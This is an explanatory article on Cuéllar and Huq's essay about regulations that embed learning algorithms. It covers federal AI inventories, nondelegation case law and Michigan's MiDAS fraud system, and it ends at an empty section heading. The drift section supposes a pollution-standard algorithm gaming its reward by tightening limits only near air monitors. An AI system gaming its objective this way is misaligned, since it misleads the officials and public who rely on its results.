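# "Artificially Intelligent Regulation" by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq (2022)

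## What the essay covers and what it means by artificially intelligent regulation

*Artificially Intelligent Regulation* (2022) is an essay by two American legal scholars, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq, about laws that contain a learning algorithm or depend heavily on one. An ordinary regulation is a text that stays the same until someone with authority rewrites it. Cuéllar and Huq consider regulations that would adjust themselves as data came in, such as an emissions limit that a program keeps recalculating. They reject both wholesale resistance to such laws and an "unthinking embrace" of them. The essay makes the case for these laws, sets out their dangers, and proposes how government should test and oversee them.

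Cuéllar is a former justice of the Supreme Court of California who had worked on regulatory policy in the Obama White House. When the essay appeared, he was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. Huq was a professor at the University of Chicago Law School and had written books on constitutional remedies and democratic decline. In January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced that Cuéllar would step down that July. He was to become director of a Stanford research center the same month, according to Social Science Space's *'Tino' Cuéllar Named Director of the Center for Advanced Study* (2026).

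The essay appeared in the Spring 2022 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. James Manyika invited the contributions and, in his introduction, *Getting AI Right* (2022), describes the issue as the journal's first on artificial intelligence since 1988. Its twenty-five essays fall into ten sections, half of them on the development of AI and half on its effects on society. Cuéllar and Huq's essay is in the section "On the law and public trust", where the other essays are mostly about why people distrust AI. Sonia Katyal, for example, argues that AI systems built without representation or participation invite the same distrust as political systems that lack them.

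### How regulation works in the United States

Congress passes a statute that sets a broad goal, such as safe workplaces or clean air, and empowers an agency to work out the details. The agency usually does this by notice-and-comment rulemaking, which means publishing a proposed rule, taking public comments, and then issuing a final rule with its reasons. The agency also enforces the rule by inspecting businesses, granting or refusing benefits, and imposing penalties. People harmed by the rule can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the agency acted lawfully and gave adequate reasons. To change the rule, the agency generally has to repeat the rulemaking procedure, which can take years. A rule that updates itself would skip that step, which explains much of what is attractive and worrying about Cuéllar and Huq's idea.

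### The definition

Cuéllar and Huq first describe artificially intelligent regulation (AIR) broadly, as any arrangement in which a complex algorithm or other artificial agent serves "either to define a legal norm or to guide its implementation". They later define it more precisely as a legal norm with a built-in algorithm "capable of learning and adapting to new information". This definition also includes "relying heavily" on an algorithm to interpret or enforce a norm, whether or not the norm contains one.

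The narrower definition is more useful because it singles out learning algorithms, which can change what the law requires after lawmakers have finished writing it. A tax table is a computation written into law too, but it needs no new theory. The definition also covers laws whose text contains no algorithm, such as a conventional rule that an agency enforces mainly through a model that picks out violators. An ordinary regulation would not count merely because a language model helped write it, since the finished rule is still just text.

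Cuéllar and Huq name four points at which AI can enter the regulatory process. The first is problem identification, where an agency might use a model to spot a new type of fraud in consumer complaints. The second is empirical inquiry, which means gathering and analyzing facts, such as how factories respond to a higher price for fuel. The third is rule formulation, or deciding what the law will require, and the fourth is rule implementation, or applying the law to particular people and firms. If AI is used only to find or study a problem, officials still decide on the rule, but the essay's four hypothetical laws give AI a much larger role.

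### Four hypothetical laws

A bank must take steps to detect money laundering, and regulators can penalize it if those steps fall short. Cuéllar and Huq imagine a statute that names a particular Bayesian learning tool, a program that revises its probability estimates as evidence arrives, as part of an adequate system. A bank that installed the tool would get a safe harbor, which is a guarantee against liability. The statute fixes the tool and the guarantee in advance, but the tool updates what it treats as suspicious, at the regulator's direction, as criminals change their methods. Cuéllar and Huq write that in each of their examples a machine "substantially displaces a different sort of human judgment", but they don't say whose. Here it would be the judgment of the bank's compliance staff about what precautions are enough, and the judgment of the examiner or court that would otherwise second-guess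 the staff.

The refugee example concerns a state benefit. An agency adopts a machine-learning instrument, as a regulation, to select people or families for resettlement. The agency settles the instrument and its purpose beforehand, but the instrument makes the selections as it takes in new information about migration, geopolitics, climate and regional economies. Caseworkers and program officials lose the most discretion. Cuéllar and Huq want to use a machine because a person would struggle to weigh so many changing sources of information quickly and accurately.

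For factories, Cuéllar and Huq imagine a pollution standard in the form of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to gain more of a specified reward. Lawmakers would have to choose the reward, and so decide how to balance cleaner air against cost. The algorithm would then adjust the emissions targets in response to what companies and their customers did, including any attempt to evade the standard. It would displace the agency's rule-writers, who today have to notice that a limit is out of date and propose a new one. This is perhaps the most radical of the four, because a private company's legal duty would change without anyone issuing a new rule.

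Cuéllar and Huq's example of vaccine allocation in a pandemic also uses reinforcement learning, but here they are more explicit that the goal stays fixed. People specify the goal, such as reducing the epidemic as much as possible, and the algorithm keeps recalculating how to reach it from data on the disease's spread, its symptoms and the public's behavior. Public-health officials would no longer decide each week which groups to vaccinate first, but they or the legislature would still have chosen the goal.

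All of these schemes still rely on human judgment, but at an earlier stage, when somebody chooses the goals, the relevant data and the way to reconcile competing values. Cuéllar and Huq stress that this person is always there and "may simply not be visible". Her decisions also differ in kind from those of a regulator today, because she makes them before considering any particular factory or family. The designers of a refugee instrument would have no information about actual future refugee flows, and would probably be engineers with little understanding of what refugees go through.

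### Where incidental use ends

Much government use of AI is more modest than this, and Cuéllar and Huq place all of it on a continuum. At one end, an agency uses an AI system once to assess whether its enforcement priorities have shifted over a decade. At the other, a statute defines a bank's duty to guard against money laundering as a specific Bayesian updating function, so the algorithm is itself the law. They write that "one might draw a line" somewhere between the two to separate AIR from incidental use, but they don't say where. Their definition depends largely on the phrase "relying heavily", and reasonable people could disagree about whether an official who nearly always accepts a model's recommendation is relying on it heavily or merely taking advice.

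Some of the real cases that open the essay fall in this middle ground. Federal law requires airport security to use body scanners trained to identify people who need further screening. In 2016, the Department of Health and Human Services created an algorithmic tool that health care providers can use to check their records systems against federal data-security rules. In both cases, an algorithm helps apply a norm that exists independently of it.

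Conventional law has a partial precedent for the far end of the continuum as well. Federal regulations can incorporate outside material, such as an industry's technical standard, by referring to it rather than reprinting it. But this covers only the edition the government has approved, and later revisions are not included automatically. Cuéllar and Huq concede that the norms governing the *Federal Register*, where federal regulations are published, may make it harder to include an algorithm that keeps changing. A statute could avoid this difficulty more easily than an agency rule could.

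The essay uses "regulation" to mean laws, rules and guidance that an agency issues within a larger legal framework. This includes government's control of its own operations, such as policing and immigration. It excludes the common law, which judges build up case by case, and proposals for "personalized" contract and tort rules, under which courts would use data to tailor the law to each individual. Cuéllar and Huq still see a likeness between artificially intelligent regulation (AIR) and the common law, since the common law adapts over time through an accumulating body of decisions and AIR would adapt through a standard inside the statute or regulation.

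### How much AI agencies already use

Cuéllar and Huq write that the era of AIR is "almost certainly at hand". Their main evidence is a count of AI tools from *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 report that found 157 of them at 64 civilian agencies, out of 142 departments, agencies and subagencies its researchers canvassed. Cuéllar wrote the report with David Freeman Engstrom, Daniel Ho and Catherine Sharkey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the Administration on agency procedure.

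The latest official figure is far larger. In April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, published a consolidated inventory for 2025 that lists 3,611 uses of AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Reports of the growth since 2024 differ because the government later revised its 2024 count from 1,757 to 2,133, the figure FedScoop reported. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% from the original count, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%.

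The counts of 157 federal AI uses in 2020 and 3,611 in 2025 aren't comparable, so they don't show that use has grown twenty-three-fold. Outside researchers compiled the 2020 count, whereas agencies must now by law report their own uses, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells them to include a use when in doubt. The guidance also covers uses that are still in development or were recently abandoned. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The counts of agencies aren't comparable either. The 2020 researchers counted subagencies separately, while a department now files one inventory for all its bureaus, so the 41 agencies that Brookings finds in the 2025 data do not mean that fewer parts of government use AI than in 2020.

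Reporting rules can greatly change the number of AI uses an agency lists. NASA's total rose from 18 in 2024 to 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started listing research and development projects that it previously left out. Other rules lower the total. The inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and Brookings adds that it misses AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that began in 2025. OMB also lets agencies report twenty common uses of commercial software collectively, including generating first drafts of documents. An agency that drafted a regulation with a chatbot might therefore have no separate entry for that use.

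AI has certainly spread in federal agencies since 2020, but these two numbers don't measure how fast. Neither number is a count of AIR. Most entries describe tools that help staff do their work under ordinary written law, and many are for science or office administration. The inventory's closest category to AIR is "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the principal basis for a consequential decision or action. Brookings counts 445 of these, about 12% of the total.

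That category has the same problem as Cuéllar and Huq's continuum. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found 32 that agencies had moved out of the higher-risk group, nine of them law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this "can be really hard to tell", because such systems usually inform a human who then decides. She would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question is easier to answer, but it would also cover much of the incidental use that Cuéllar and Huq want to leave out.

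### The separate question of AI in private hands

"Artificially Intelligent Regulation" is about AI used within the law itself. Cuéllar and Huq address the separate question of how the law should treat a company's AI, such as a social network's feed or a medical device, in *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in January 2022. The two subjects sometimes overlap. For example, the money-laundering statute would require a private bank to use an algorithm.

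Cuéllar and Huq begin by proposing the "AI system" as the thing to regulate. They define it as a "sociotechnical embodiment of public policy" that someone has written into a learning program and placed in a particular institution. The definition includes the institution because a regulator can learn little from code alone. Their main illustration is MiDAS, a system Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. It falsely accused 40,000 residents. Until the pandemic, the state employed only twelve people to resolve fraud allegations, and claimants had few ways to submit information or get a mistake corrected. A regulator who examined only the software would have missed that thin staffing and poor channels for appeal made the algorithm's output binding in practice, whatever its formal status.

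Cuéllar and Huq also want regulators to ask what policy a system embodies before asking whether it violates anyone's rights. Following the political scientists Karen Orren and Stephen Skowronek, they define a right as a claim that one person can enforce in court against another person or an institution. A policy is an authoritative commitment to a goal or course of action. Changes to an algorithm seldom affect just two parties. If Michigan had adjusted MiDAS to miss fewer frauds, it would also have changed the number and mix of honest people the system accused. Patterns like these show up only across large groups, so they are hard to see in a lawsuit about one claimant.

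In Michigan, opponents of MiDAS succeeded in court on the ground that it denied people due process. Cuéllar and Huq accept that rights have a place, but they think the challenge failed to convey the deeper worry, that the governor was pursuing an unpopular austerity policy through a formula few people would ever see. That seems right, but the case also shows why rights are useful, since a lawsuit gave the people affected a way to fight the system without first winning an argument about the welfare state.

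Cuéllar and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes later led the group that published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* for the state in June 2025. The report covered private developers of the most capable AI models and favored public disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

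## The case for putting learning algorithms into law

Cuéllar and Huq think government may have good reasons to move human judgment from applying a rule to designing it. Their broadest claim is that a norm written as a program could be easier to inspect and hold to account than the scattered decisions of many officials. It would also be easier to transfer from one institution to another. They claim several more specific benefits too, and defend some much more fully than others.

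### Making government state its trade-offs

A statute can require an agency to protect the public "adequately" without specifying how much expense the protection is worth. An algorithm can't be trained on an instruction that vague, because training works by minimizing a cost function, a formula that assigns a number to each kind of error based on how bad it is. Someone has to choose those numbers, and Cuéllar and Huq see this as a chance to show the public both what a regulation is for and what the government is willing to give up for it.

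Coglianese and Lehr (2017) make a similar point in *Regulating by Robot*, an article on whether US law allows agencies to make decisions by algorithm. An agency that sets the relative weight of false positives and false negatives has to put a number on a value judgment it would normally make qualitatively. They also ask who should have the power to choose that number, and whether moral deliberation can be expressed as a table of error rates.

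Politics is a further difficulty, because bills often need vague wording to pass. Coglianese and Lehr cite an earlier observation by Cuéllar that agreement on a general goal rarely turns into agreement on how an agency should carry it out. A legislature that had to vote on exactly how much weight to give a missed criminal might pass nothing, or leave the number to the agency. The public also learns about the trade-off only if the government publishes the formula. Coglianese and Lehr think it could usually do so even when a contractor's methods are a trade secret, because the secret would be how the program minimizes the formula's value, not the formula itself.

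### An invented example

Imagine a statute that requires a bank to report a transaction whenever a program finds it suspicious enough. Call the probability that the transaction is criminal *p*. Reporting an honest transaction has a cost, C_false alarm, which covers the investigator's time and the customer's trouble. Failing to report a criminal one has a cost, C_miss. The expected cost of reporting is (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm, and the expected cost of not reporting is *p* × C_miss. Reporting is the cheaper option when

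*p* > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

Suppose the legislature sets the two costs at 1 and 99, which makes the threshold 1/100, or 1%. Suppose also that one transaction in 1,000 is criminal, a base rate of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. The program detects a warning sign, such as a run of cash deposits, that is 20 times as common in criminal transactions as in honest ones. Under Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio gives new odds of 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. This is above the 1% threshold, so the bank must report the transaction.

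Launderers then change their methods, and the sign becomes only five times as common in criminal transactions as in lawful ones. The program learns this from new cases. The odds are now 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5%, and the duty to report lapses although nobody has amended the statute. The legislature can restore the duty by raising the weight on a miss to 249, which lowers the threshold to 1/250, or 0.4%.

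| Stage | Likelihood ratio | Probability of crime | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Must the bank report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 20 | about 2% | 99 | 1% | Yes |
| Launderers adapt | 5 | about 0.5% | 99 | 1% | No |
| Legislature raises the cost of a miss | 5 | about 0.5% | 249 | 0.4% | Yes |

The fall in the likelihood ratio from 20 to 5 is a factual estimate learned from data, and more data could show that it is wrong. The rise in the cost of a miss from 99 to 249 is a political choice, which data cannot prove correct. Under the original law, banks reported about 50 honest transactions with this sign for every criminal one. Restoring the duty means accepting about 200. Bank staff and examiners already make this trade-off, usually without writing it down, so the cost function makes the choice easier to find and argue about. But the example also shows that learning alone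 can end a legal duty, which some of the legislators who voted for the law might not have expected.

### Adapting between acts of Congress

Congress changes a statute only when both chambers pass a bill and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Cuéllar and Huq argue that a learning tool would let a legislature set a goal once and still benefit from information that did not exist when it voted. In the money-laundering example, the tool could find new warning signs, so the duty to report would extend to methods that launderers adopt later.

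Greece ran a public rule of roughly this kind in 2020. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes Eva, a system that chose which arriving travelers had to take a COVID-19 test. Eva operated at all 40 points of entry from August 6 to November 1. Greece could test only a fraction of arrivals, and about 2 in 1,000 of those it tested were infected.

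Every household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and its members' ages and genders. Eva grouped travelers into types, using recent test results to separate especially risky regions from the rest of their country, and estimated each type's infection rate daily. It used some of the day's tests on the types that looked riskiest and others on types with little recent data, because an outbreak among those travelers could otherwise go unnoticed. The selected travelers isolated until their results came back, within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used the results to update its estimates. Health officials set the number of tests available at each border post, but the algorithm alone allocated them.

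Bastani and colleagues had no randomized trial, so they estimated how many infected travelers other policies would have found by reweighting Eva's results according to how likely it had been to select each kind of traveler. In August and September, Eva caught 1.85 times as many infected travelers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies that targeted travelers by their home country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. In October, when there were fewer arrivals for each test, the ratios fell to 1.36 for random testing and 1.09 to 1.14 for the other policies. Published case counts typically lagged nine days behind infections among travelers, so a fixed rule tied to those counts would have reacted late.

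The people who evaluated Eva had also built and run it, and the comparisons depend on a statistical model. Even so, the evaluation is good evidence that an adaptive rule can outperform a simple written one under the right conditions. Eva's conditions were very favorable, because results came back in two days and few people would dispute the measure of success. A refugee program might wait years to learn whether its placements worked, and people would disagree about what "worked" means. Coglianese and Lehr drew a similar contrast before the pandemic, writing that analysts know enough about how disease spreads to model infections in a hospital, but that regulators of complex finance or industry often don't understand the causes well enough to build a realistic simulation.

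Eva is a less encouraging example of making trade-offs explicit. The government could also "grey-list" a country by requiring a negative test before travel, which kept infected people out but cut travel from the country by about 39%. Bastani and colleagues could in theory have calculated the best cut-off from the relative value of fewer infections and more visitors, but they found it difficult to get those preferences from officials. The officials wanted to stay flexible and consider other factors, so nobody wrote down a cost function for this choice, which was the most political one.

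### Does it remove discretion or move it?

Legislators suffer agency costs when regulators don't do what the legislators wanted. Regulators may have different political preferences, sit too close to the industry they oversee, or not work very hard. Judicial review is one remedy, but Cuéllar and Huq point out that companies can use lawsuits to delay good rules, and that an agency with a small budget may do nothing for fear of being sued. Judicial review also gives companies a reason to lobby over who becomes a judge.

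If a law had a built-in algorithm, legislators would put their judgments into the tool and so "drain away later discretion about how a law is enforced". Cuéllar and Huq expect that translating between words and code would take fewer resources than litigation does now. They give no figures for either, and litigation would not disappear, since they also want designs that make judicial review easier.

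The argument works best if the legislature itself specifies the tool. In the invented example, a statute could fix the costs at 1 and 99, name the source of the training data and require a new law to change either. A regulator who was friendly with the banks could not then quietly raise the threshold. But in the essay's own examples, regulators direct the money-laundering tool's updates and adopt the refugee instrument. An agency that can change 99 to 249, or decide which past transactions count as criminal in the training data, still has most of its discretion, but uses it where outsiders are less likely to look.

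Cuéllar and Huq concede much of this. They write that legislators would have to rely on technologists and coders, and that the danger of capture by private interests returns unless legislators can trust those people and the sources of the data. Coglianese and Lehr add the more mundane risk that junior analysts will make important choices about an algorithm without realizing how far their effects reach. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, is more hopeful, arguing that responsible use of machine learning might serve democratic accountability better than current practice. AIR seems to move discretion more often than it removes it, except with tools that a legislature specifies in detail.

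Evidence could settle the question, but the essay offers none. Researchers would need a record of every change to a tool's cost function, training data and manual overrides, including who made it. They could then check whether the tool's behavior shifted after a new administration took office or an industry lobbied the agency, when neither the statute nor the underlying facts had changed. If several states adopted similar laws, some with legislated cost functions and some with agency-chosen ones, researchers could compare how far each group's results strayed from what its legislature had asked for, and how many lawsuits each group produced. If agencies under legislated cost functions strayed less, without more lawsuits, that would strongly support Cuéllar and Huq.

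### Voters and the dead hand

A legislature has limited control over what happens to a law after passing it. Later legislatures can pull an agency toward their own preferences by threatening its budget or pressing its leaders, without passing a new law. Cuéllar and Huq think AIR would shift power back to the enacting legislature, because that legislature would set both the law's goal and the method for updating the law. More would depend on the original vote, when the public is most likely to be paying attention, and less on quiet pressure afterwards. Voters could then more easily judge their representatives by the laws they had enacted.

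This is plausible, but it assumes that voters can tell what a cost function will do and that the results will appear while the legislators who voted for it are still in office. A law designed to adapt for decades might have its most important effects long after they leave.

That long life is the source of what Cuéllar and Huq call the "dead hand of the past". An ordinary law fits less well as circumstances change, and eventually somebody has to revise or reinterpret it, which gives the current majority a chance to reshape it. An adaptive law might never become obsolete in this way, and could go on effectively advancing the goals of a coalition that lost power long ago. A later majority could repeal it, but only by getting a new statute through the whole legislative process, and it would have lost some of the informal influence that legislators have over agencies today.

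A tool that keeps a regulator from departing from the enacted goal also makes it harder for a newly elected majority to change course through the regulator. The public gains from this rigidity if the regulator would otherwise have followed an industry's preferences, but may lose if it would have followed the new majority's. An expiration date would force each new legislature to decide again, but it would give up some of the durability that makes the idea attractive.

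### Cheaper access to law

Litigation is so expensive and complicated that many people never seek the remedies the law gives them. Cuéllar and Huq suggest that AIR might help these people, which they offer as a reason not to assume that AI always concentrates power. This is the least developed part of their case, and they say little about how it would work. Their one example is LegalZoom, a website that helps people plan their estates, but that is a private service for using ordinary law, not a law that contains an algorithm. A conventional benefits rule with a good calculator might show a claimant what she was owed just as well as a rule she could run at home.

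### What the Supreme Court has done about delegation

Cuéllar and Huq wrote that adaptive statutes could be especially valuable if the Supreme Court put new limits on Congress's power to give agencies broad authority. The nondelegation doctrine already requires Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow, but this requirement is weak. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. When the essay appeared, a revival of the doctrine looked possible because four justices had signaled support for one in *Gundy v. United States* (2019).

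The first big change was *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Congress may still give an agency discretion, but an agency can no longer rely on ambiguity to get it.

A year later, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court declined by six votes to three to tighten the nondelegation doctrine. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate for the telecommunications companies that pay into the fund, requiring only that their contributions be "sufficient". Each quarter, a formula sets the rate by dividing the fund's projected expenses by the companies' projected revenue. A private nonprofit corporation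 prepares the projections. The rate was 25.2% at the start of 2022.

The formula is a fairly close precedent for AIR, even though it doesn't learn, because it changes what companies owe as new figures come in, without new legislation. The majority found that the statute gave enough guidance. It approved the private corporation's role because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can revise the projections and has the final say.

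The next major ruling was about how clearly Congress must authorize executive action. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive can claim a power of great economic or political importance. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, while three more reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The Court had already used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in June 2022, soon after the essay came out.

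These rulings strengthen the argument only a little. The Court has not revived the nondelegation doctrine, which is the event Cuéllar and Huq had in mind, and Congress can still delegate under general standards. Vague statutes are now less useful to agencies, which gives Congress a reason to write more detailed ones, such as a statute with its own cost function. But it would be much simpler for Congress to state explicitly that the agency has discretion. If the Court did revive the doctrine, a law requiring an agency to build an algorithm would be a delegation like any other, and only a tool that Congress had largely specified itself would avoid the problem.

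The Court's ruling on a separate question in *Trump v. Slaughter* may matter more. On June 29, 2026, it overruled a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of some agencies from being fired at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that the decision probably applies to other commissions that issue binding regulations. Congress expected many such bodies to have some independence from the White House when it created them, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Legislators have therefore lost one way of keeping an agency loyal to the statute instead of the president, and an algorithm fixed by law might replace part of it. An algorithm that the agency could update would not do this, because the president would have more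 control over the people updating it.

### A more favorable legal view

Coglianese and Lehr are more confident than Cuéllar and Huq that existing law can accommodate algorithms. They argue that a machine-learning system needs a precise goal to run, and that such a goal easily meets the requirement that delegated power come with an intelligible principle, since courts have accepted instructions as loose as acting in the "public interest". Courts dislike delegation to private companies, but Coglianese and Lehr think delegation to an algorithm is different because an algorithm has no self-interest and officials choose what it optimizes. They compare the algorithm to a thermometer that food regulators use to decide how cold to store fish.

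*Consumers' Research* fits this view well because it kept the test on which Cuéllar and Huq's argument depends. But *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, which they had expected to protect an agency that decided on its own to hand work to an algorithm, though they warned that the courts might change their approach.

However, Cuéllar and Huq are mostly optimistic about something more modest than AIR. They do discuss Los Angeles traffic lights, where a learning system sets the signals and no official decides when a light turns red. But for more complex rules, they mainly picture an agency using an algorithm to choose among options people have written in advance, then issuing the chosen option as an ordinary regulation. If new data led to a different choice, the agency would need a new rulemaking unless it qualified for an exemption. In a footnote, they consider a rule that lets an algorithm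 keep setting the standard, which is essentially AIR. They think this would probably avoid repeated rulemaking but "might be legally problematic", because agencies have to explain their decisions. They also expect people to keep making the most consequential regulatory choices, since the values involved are too hard to specify mathematically.

Cuéllar and Huq also differ from Coglianese and Lehr on human control. Coglianese and Lehr consider an algorithm lawful largely because officials can reject its output, change it or "pull the plug". The Court likewise approved the arrangement in *Consumers' Research* because the FCC kept final authority. But Cuéllar and Huq's agency-cost argument depends on taking that authority away from the agency. A tool that officials can override at any time is easier to defend in court but does less to keep them to what the legislature wanted.

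## The objections: drift, legitimacy and unequal harm

If officials can't override a tool, they also can't correct it when it goes wrong. Cuéllar and Huq accept that AIR's design creates this danger, and they name several others.

### The risks Cuéllar and Huq accept

AIR would give new influence to computer scientists and engineers, a group with little diversity of gender, race or ethnicity. Cuéllar and Huq think these fields could become more diverse, as biology and medicine did, but only through sustained institutional change.

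The rule could also drift, gradually coming to require something its makers did not intend. One cause is a badly specified reward. If the pollution standard were rewarded based on readings at fixed air monitors, it could learn to tighten limits on factories near the monitors and relax them elsewhere, which would improve the score without cleaning the air overall. Another cause is deliberate manipulation. A company that exaggerated the cost of cutting emissions could lead the standard to treat cuts as too expensive to require.

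Drift is hard to distinguish from the adaptation that makes AIR attractive. In the hypothetical money-laundering law, the lapse of the duty to report could count as either. Somebody has to judge which it was, and Cuéllar and Huq concede that this may require the same mix of experts, accountable officials and competing interest groups that optimists expected AIR to make unnecessary. If so, AIR would save less effort than the optimists hoped.

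Few members of the public could follow how such a rule changed, although Cuéllar and Huq point out that the same is true of many existing laws. Officials might use that obscurity to blame the algorithm for their own decisions. Cuéllar and Huq therefore want public accountability, which they define as a requirement that "some people must accept responsibility for the use of coercive authority". Those people must take account of its material and emotional consequences, including lost income, a damaged reputation and the loss of interesting work. An agency could publish its code and refund everyone it had wrongly charged and still not meet this requirement.

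Cuéllar and Huq are most concerned about bias when "the use of AI imposes material harms on a historically subordinated group". The harm can be unintended, since programmers from outside the group may not know or think about its circumstances. An agency therefore couldn't defend a tool just by showing that its code never mentions race. Their definition of bias is narrower than a statistician's, which might include any systematic error. It leaves out serious errors that affect everyone alike, so the accountability requirement has to deal with those.

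### What would make such a rule legitimate

Cuéllar and Huq don't think a good initial goal legitimizes whatever a rule later becomes. As the rule evolves, they want "concentrically larger circles of people" to understand certain things about how it performs, starting with agency officials and the parties it regulates. The people it affects should be able to debate, in terms the public understands, whether it is working well given the jurisdiction's other legal commitments. They add that some uses of coercion may be illegitimate without human oversight.

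These conditions are practical in that they mostly concern how a system performs, which people can often judge without reading its code. A voter doesn't need to understand a neural network to see a problem when an agency has to reverse most of its fraud findings. But the conditions are also vague, because Cuéllar and Huq don't say how far the circles must widen or which uses of coercion need a human being. Seizing someone's wages, which Michigan has tried to do without a human being, seems an obvious candidate.

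### How Michigan's system accused people

*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system, checked for fraud. It looked for mismatches between a claimant's reports and the records of employers or state agencies. It also spread a person's earnings evenly across each quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job, MiDAS would treat her as having earned $500 in every week. If she truthfully reported no income for the tenth week, MiDAS would automatically classify her report as fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, and the state could take it from her wages, tax refunds and bank account.

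Published error rates differ because they cover different sets of cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a rate of 93%, based on an early review of only some cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave the final figures in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). On review, the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and the claimants had not appealed, and 44% of the 22,589 findings that the computer had started and an investigator had then handled.

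These figures come from the agency's review of its own work. They are also error rates for accusations of fraud, not for overpayments. In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but hadn't meant to defraud anyone. Investigators seem to have helped, though they may have received different kinds of cases. Still, a reversal rate of 44% shows that putting a person in the process is not much of a safeguard by itself.

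In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, one of the people MiDAS accused, that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June and withdrew the accusation only in September 2015. He and others sued. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that they could seek damages from the state for alleged violations of their constitutional right to due process. The court did not decide whether the violations had happened.

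The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Only some of the roughly 40,000 people MiDAS had wrongly accused could claim a share. They had to have been forced to pay, or to have lost tax refunds, without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The settlement provided some accountability, but it came more than ten years after the system's launch. It also falls well short of Cuéllar and Huq's definition, which would require particular people to answer for the bankruptcies and lost homes that Calo and Citron describe.

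MiDAS was probably not AIR, because Calo and Citron describe fixed rules that programmers had written in advance, not rules learned from data. It therefore provides no evidence about drift. It does bear on accountability, since a learning system could just as easily have automatic penalties, poor notices and too few staff.

Learning might even have made MiDAS worse. Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from those years, or about 7%. A system that learned from its own record, and counted every unchallenged finding as correct, would have relied more on the averaging formula. A system that learned from careful human reviews might have dropped the formula, which accounted for 72% of reversals by May 2017, according to the agency's progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

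### Does AI always serve the powerful?

Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, argues in *Atlas of AI* (2021) that AI is "invariably designed to amplify the forms of power" it serves. Cuéllar and Huq quote this line to disagree with it.

Michigan offers good evidence for Crawford's view. Calo and Citron report that in 2011 the legislature stopped requiring the agency to get a court order before it seized wages, tax refunds or bank funds. Officials then bought a system they expected to eliminate 400 jobs, a third of the agency's staff. In the system's first year, fines rose from $3 million to $69 million. The government chose what the system would look for, and unemployed people had no comparable tool for finding benefits that the state had wrongly denied them. A more accurate algorithm would not have changed that imbalance. AIR could make it last longer, because the people who write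 a cost function would decide what the system aims for years afterwards.

Cuéllar and Huq reply that predictions like Crawford's rest on "a questionable disregard of democratic agency". Governments can refuse a technology or give it up. Some American cities have banned certain uses of facial recognition while others have bought it, and the Los Angeles police abandoned a crime-prediction program in April 2020. Cuéllar and Huq also note that regulation has advanced civil rights, workplace safety and consumer protection, and they see AIR as one more kind of regulation.

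The examples of refusal show that governments don't have to adopt AI, but Crawford's claim is about what happens when they do. A better counterexample would be a government algorithm that gave poor or marginalized people more power than they had before, and the essay doesn't describe one. Crawford's "invariably" is still too strong, since ordinary regulation has sometimes helped such people and there is no clear reason why regulation that uses an algorithm never could. Crawford's view is harder to dismiss if it is limited to what usually happens when a government buys AI to save money.

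### What an agency gives up when it automates

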